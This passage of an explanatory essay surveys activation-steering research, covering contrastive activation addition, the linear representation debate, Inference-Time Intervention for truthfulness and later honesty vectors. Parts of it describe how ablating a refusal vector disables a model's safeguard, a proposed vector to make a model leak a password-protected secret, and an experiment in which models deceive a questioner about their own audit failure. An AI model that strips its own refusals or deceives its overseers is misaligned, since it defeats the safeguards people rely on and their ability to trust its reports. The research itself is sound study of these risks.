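| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions, and scores on a broad test of knowledge barely changed. These results are much better evidence than a few chosen completions. They came from a larger model trained with RLHF, on questions that were not used to build the vectors. The result for sycophancy, the exception, depended on how it was measured.

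### Reliability across inputs and models

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of contrastive activation addition varied greatly between inputs, which an average can hide. Some behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength, and on some inputs steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Vectors that worked in the setting where the researchers built them also tended to work in new settings.

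Part of the measured effect can also come from something other than the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether an act is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, always labelling those answers A, B and C. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", the vector for "expected" should push the model towards A if it encodes the meaning, but towards C if it encodes the old letter.

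The vectors mostly followed the answer's letter rather than its intended meaning. With the original labels, steering moved the model towards the target answer by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the five other labellings, steering still pushed the model towards the old letter by between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with only 15% of the vector's squared length produced 96% of the letter effect. The effect nearly disappeared when the team recorded activations before the model had seen the answer options.

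Like White's smile vector, these vectors captured an unintended difference between the two sides. This didn't happen on a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, where the vectors followed the meaning under all five relabellings.

Gao and colleagues also retested three of the 2023 vectors on smaller Llama 2 chat models, comparing multiple-choice answers with free text. The hallucination vector worked in both. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers, but they detected none in free text. The sycophancy vector produced no gain on multiple choice and a clear one in free text. The flat sycophancy scores in the table above therefore understate that vector's effect, and the refusal scores may overstate the effect of the refusal vector.

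*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether such results carry over between models, though it covers methods related to contrastive activation addition and not that method itself. It studied up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods compress worked examples into a vector. The researcher shows the model several pairs, such as a country and its capital, records the activations, and then puts them into a run with no examples to see whether the model can still do the task. One method, function vectors, adds the average output of selected attention heads, while the other replaces a layer's activations.

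The team counted how often the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave. Function vectors did so for 20% of combinations of model and task with their default settings, and for 52% after an extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. The replacement method did so for 35%. The best layer varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. The team looked for a cause in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern.

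These results show that we can't assume a vector method that works on one or two models will work on the next. Da Silva and colleagues blamed this partly on interpretability researchers' habit of sharing exciting results in blog posts with little formal evaluation. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had made a similar complaint about the Forum two years earlier.

### Are concepts directions?

A steering vector can fail because someone estimated it badly, so unreliable steering doesn't refute linear representation. More direct evidence counts against the strong version, which holds that models represent all their features as directions. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Adding the same vector v can't move every day on a circle to the next, because seven additions would lead from Monday back to Monday, so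 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, considers the strong version almost certainly false, though he accepts that some features are approximately linear.

The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, and Lee and colleagues list the work of Turner's team as part of it. They object that nothing could refute this version, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time, and saying whether it concerns what a linear probe can read or what the model uses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also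 argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ over which representations they treat as the same.

By that standard, the May 2023 post supports a narrow claim about use. In GPT-2-XL, a few directions for mood and topic, added at certain early and middle layers, shifted the output as intended on the prompts the team tried. The post doesn't show which other concepts behave this way. One clue comes from later work by Merullo and colleagues, described in the survey, which found that a linear map could recover a related fact, such as a country's capital, when the two names often appeared together in the training data. The map failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. It is still unknown whether frequency causes the linear structure, or why experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers when most of the mathematical theory that predicts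 them covers only the last layer.

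## May and June 2023: value for alignment and the Inference-Time Intervention result

Turner's team wrote in the post that they were unsure of the method's value for alignment, and one of them expressed the same uncertainty in the comments. At worst, it would only change a model's style. In the optimistic case, developers could use it to quickly change a model's goals, for example by adding a "be nice" vector with a coefficient of +3.

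### Why a vector might reach a model's goals

The optimistic case starts from the idea that a network's weights determine how it behaves in general, while its activations carry information about its current situation. Julian Schulz, whom the team quoted, connected this to shard theory, the view that a trained system has many values that become active in different situations, rather than a single overriding goal. If that is right, the value guiding the network's behavior depends on the situation, so the activations should encode it and adding a vector could change it.

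Turner thought a vector would strongly trigger a motive such as helpfulness if three conditions held: the weights already contained the machinery for that motive, some direction engaged the machinery without much disturbing other abilities, and a pair of inputs differed mainly along that direction. He thought the hard part was knowing which inputs to use. The first condition means that a vector can't activate a motive that training never produced, so Turner did not expect steering to replace RLHF even in the best case.

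The team's best evidence about goals was ambiguous and came from the maze network. A reader of Turner's March post suggested that the top-right vector changed what the network perceived without changing its values. The vector came from comparing a maze that had a path towards the corner with one that didn't. Adding it might make the network respond as if such a path existed, and the mouse would then head for the corner for the same reasons as before. This would also explain why subtracting the vector had little effect, since there was no path to remove.

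Tristan Hume suggested testing language models by telling a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, checking that it does so, and then adding an "I can't keep secrets" vector. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could get the model to reveal its secret this way, across a range of situations, within eight months of research. Success would show more than a change of mood, because the vector would have to overcome an explicit instruction. But it wouldn't show whether the vector had changed the model's priorities or only made it lose track of the instruction.

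### Thomas Kwa's assessment

Kwa, the post's most enthusiastic reader, wrote that it reduced his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from AI, by around 1%. Another commenter asked what he was ranking below it, suggesting RLHF, debate (having AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge), adversarial training, and mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out the algorithms inside a network).

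Kwa replied that alignment needs tools for getting AI systems to behave in ways people choose, and that no other work he had seen showed as much promise for fine control over a system's internals. He preferred it to RLHF because RLHF uses one black box, the reward model, to steer another, and researchers learn little about either. Debate, he said, had run into serious problems and also revealed little about models' internals. He considered mechanistic interpretability slow, whereas Turner's team had already made a model do a variety of interesting things. He knew of no clearly positive result from the adversarial training work he had in mind.

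He also preferred editing activations to editing weights, because a future system's dangerous reasoning might be hard to trace to its weights. One commenter objected that a deceptive ability may be inactive most of the time, which would make it easier to find in the weights.

Kwa didn't believe anyone could add a "be nice" vector to a system capable of building nanotechnology and expect good results, and he thought the field needed better theory first. He doubted that the method would work where alignment would need it, such as in stopping AI debaters from colluding to mislead their judge. He also disliked the team's earlier name for the technique, "algebraic value editing", because nobody knew what a model's values were. Turner said he had dropped the name for that reason.

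On 25 May, Kwa moved RLHF ahead of the post because of what it could get systems to do, though he still thought activation editing had opened up more promising directions. That position is more defensible, because RLHF was already producing useful assistants, while activation addition had steered GPT-2-XL into producing text about weddings. His argument about understanding was partly a hope, since Turner's team could steer the model without knowing why the method worked.

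### What readers had predicted

In March, before publishing any results on language models, Turner had asked readers to estimate the chance that his team would claim a working vector for each of four behaviours. The team itself would judge whether each vector worked. One reader then created markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Turner had not made any himself, partly because he worried that market prices would anchor people's guesses.

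Three readers posted the following forecasts in the comments.

| Vector | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Result in the May post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking French | 85% | 80% | 95% | Not found in an hour |
| Love | 80% | 70% | 70% | Worked when paired with "Hate" |
| Accepting death | 80% | 20% | 70% | A "Want to die" vector changed the text |
| Truth-telling | 50% | 10% | 25% | Not among the demonstrations |

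All three readers gave French the highest chance of working and truth-telling the lowest. French was the one behaviour in the table that the team tried and failed to produce. The first reader expected vectors could make a model write less fiction or fewer conspiracy theories, but doubted that this would make it more truthful in other situations. In June, a separate team reported a vector method for truthfulness, and readers raised a similar doubt about it.

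### How Inference-Time Intervention works

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) aimed to make Meta's LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. The team used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as a question about what scholars before Columbus thought about the shape of the Earth. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave the team 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false.

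ITI acts on attention heads. Each layer's attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a short vector that the layer transforms and adds to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on every question and answer, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
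3. For each of these heads, subtract its average output for false answers from its average output for true answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is the head's direction θ.
4. While the model writes, shift each chosen head's output along its direction at every token:

new output = old output + 15 × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. The team chose the 48 and the 15 by testing different values on 81 of the questions. Since the shift never changes, it is equivalent to adding one constant vector per layer, and Li and colleagues point out that it can be built permanently into the model's biases.

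The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many heads' probes did no better than chance. On the Forum, the team contrasted the best probe's accuracy with the model's own answers, which were truthful only about 30% of the time, and concluded that the model had information its answers didn't reflect. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe only has to choose between "true" and "false". The dataset contains more false answers than true ones, so a probe that always chose "false" would be right about 56% of the time.

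The choice of direction mattered a lot. In a comparison on LLaMA-7B, the difference in means raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. Using the probe's own weights as the direction raised it only to 34.8%, and a random direction to 31.2%. A simple case shows how the first two can differ. If the activations for true and false answers are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier points along

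Σ⁻¹ × (mean for true answers − mean for false answers)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. This helps a probe classify answers, but the resulting vector no longer points from the typical false answer to the typical true one. The size of the gap surprised Turner, who took it as further evidence that probes often find directions that have little influence on what a model writes.

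### Results against fine-tuning and prompting

Li and colleagues compared ITI with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Each method could use 5% of the questions, or about 41.

| Method on LLaMA-7B | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
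| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

ITI beat fine-tuning on the main score but lost to prompting, and adding it to prompting gained only about two percentage points. This careful comparison came a month after the May post, and AxBench later also found prompting ahead of steering on a larger scale.

The paper's best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI doubled Alpaca's score, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, it raised the score from 51.5% to 74.0%. For these experiments, the team drew the directions from half the questions instead of 5% and did not run few-shot prompting for comparison. The extra data probably wasn't decisive, since LLaMA-7B did no better with half the questions than with 5%.

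Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA-7B's average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, an increase of about 38% in perplexity, and Vicuna's perplexity roughly doubled. ITI raised perplexity far more than adding the wedding vector to GPT-2-XL's middle layers did.

The team applied the same directions to three other tests in multiple-choice form to see whether the effect carried over. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (quiz questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge).

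### A truth direction or a careful persona?

Turner regarded ITI as an independently developed form of activation addition that averages over many examples and intervenes only on selected heads. He said the result made him more optimistic about redirecting models without damaging their abilities, about vectors for more abstract traits, including the secret-spilling one, and about alignment overall. He thought the gains on the other tests were decent but had hoped for larger ones.

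Another reader also liked the paper but was more cautious after going through the sample answers. TruthfulQA uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 to grade answers, and this reader guessed that it had misgraded 10 to 20% of them. Li and colleagues had compared its grades with human ones and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness, but they saw no sign that it favoured the steered or the unsteered model. Random grading errors would hide part of the improvement. If the grader gets 15% of answers wrong regardless of their content, a measured gain of 17.5 points in truthfulness corresponds to a real gain of 25. Errors would exaggerate the gain only if the grader overrated the steered model's answers more than the unsteered model's, for instance because they sounded more careful.

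The same reader's main objection was that much of the improvement seemed to come from style. The steered model was humbler, stuck more closely to facts, and avoided the traps in the questions. ITI might therefore be evoking the persona of a writer who hesitates to make claims without good evidence. A model could imitate such a writer without an internal direction for truth, although knowing the facts would help. The reader added that Li and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, and that prompting should be good at producing this kind of change.

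The paper's numbers partly support this. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the share that were informative. With steering, this fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B, as one would expect if steering made their answers more hesitant. For Alpaca it barely changed, so refusing to answer can't explain the doubling of its score. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence. In that test the model writes nothing and only has to give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones, and with 5% of the data ITI improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by just 0.2 points. The gains on MMLU and Natural Questions are evidence against this explanation, because a cautious tone doesn't help a model choose between fixed answers.

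Later research makes a truth direction more plausible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple true and false statements and looked for directions that separated the two. Shifting a model's activations along these directions made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The persona theory does not easily explain this result, since a more careful writer should not start accepting falsehoods.

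A single direction is probably too simple a description of how models represent truth, though. Li and colleagues had already found that a second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still did better than chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in nine models, the information separating correct from incorrect statements occupied three to eight dimensions, and that a linear classifier separated them as well as any nonlinear one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements, but in a subspace of several dimensions.

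So models probably represent truth in a roughly linear way, but ITI's vectors may not isolate it. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more guarded than false ones, and for some questions the reference answer is "I have no comment". A difference in means captures that caution along with the truth, just as White's smile vector captured gender. The persona objection is therefore still a reasonable explanation for part of ITI's effect, though not for everything that later researchers found.

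Vectors for honesty have a related problem. *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared a model's activations when it was told to answer truthfully and when it was told to lie. They found a vector that seemed to represent truth and could use it to make the model more or less honest. But *Caught and Corrected*, a more recent experiment, warns that a vector found this way may track obedience to a role rather than honesty. In its 48 scenarios, which never mention lying, a model discovers an awkward fact, such as its own failure in an audit, and then has to answer a direct question about it. All four models tested deceived the questioner in a substantial fraction of runs, and the experiment derives its vector by comparing the model's honest and deceptive answers. This deception is closer to the kind that worries alignment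 researchers, because the model chooses it without being told to.

### Turner's forecast and the use of steering by AI companies

In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot whose altered activations made it keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner returned to LessWrong to "claim the points" for having predicted the importance of activation engineering, and called himself "extremely prescient". In January 2023, when the cheese vector was his only evidence, he had given a 60% chance that the technique could quickly modify a language model's values.

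The record mostly supports him. He made the forecast before his team had steered any language model, and the technique did become a large research field. But he lowered his estimate to 35% in early March, when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later. He also wrote at the time that whether the technique would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question. Golden Gate Claude doesn't settle that question, because making a model talk constantly about a bridge is a change of topic, much like the effect of the wedding vector.

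A better example for safety is the refusal vector that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They averaged the difference in activations between responses that refused a request and responses that didn't. Adding this vector made a model refuse far more often, and removing it made the model refuse far less. The vector can therefore control a behaviour that developers deliberately train into their models, but someone with access to a model's activations can also use it to disable that safeguard.

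In their Gemini project, Turner and Kurzeja tried to turn the hopes of 2023 into a tool for a leading company. Partly because of ITI, they expected steering to improve on both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. They also hoped to make vectors quickly enough to counter newly discovered jailbreaks. But a truthfulness vector reduced accuracy on MMLU when the model reasoned step by step, even on the earlier version of Gemini 1.5, where steering worked best. The team concluded that a product would need conditional steering, which applies a vector only to some inputs.

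Their experience also supports the doubts about TruthfulQA. When the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash answered TruthfulQA questions in free text, another Gemini model picked the steered answers over the unsteered ones 56.6% of the time. On the updated model, steering made free-text answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by grading them blind. By then they had decided that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, and that their vector might only have made the model better at detecting simple patterns in the answer choices. In their 2025 account they were still enthusiastic about conditional steering with trained vectors, mainly as a way to fix specific failures.
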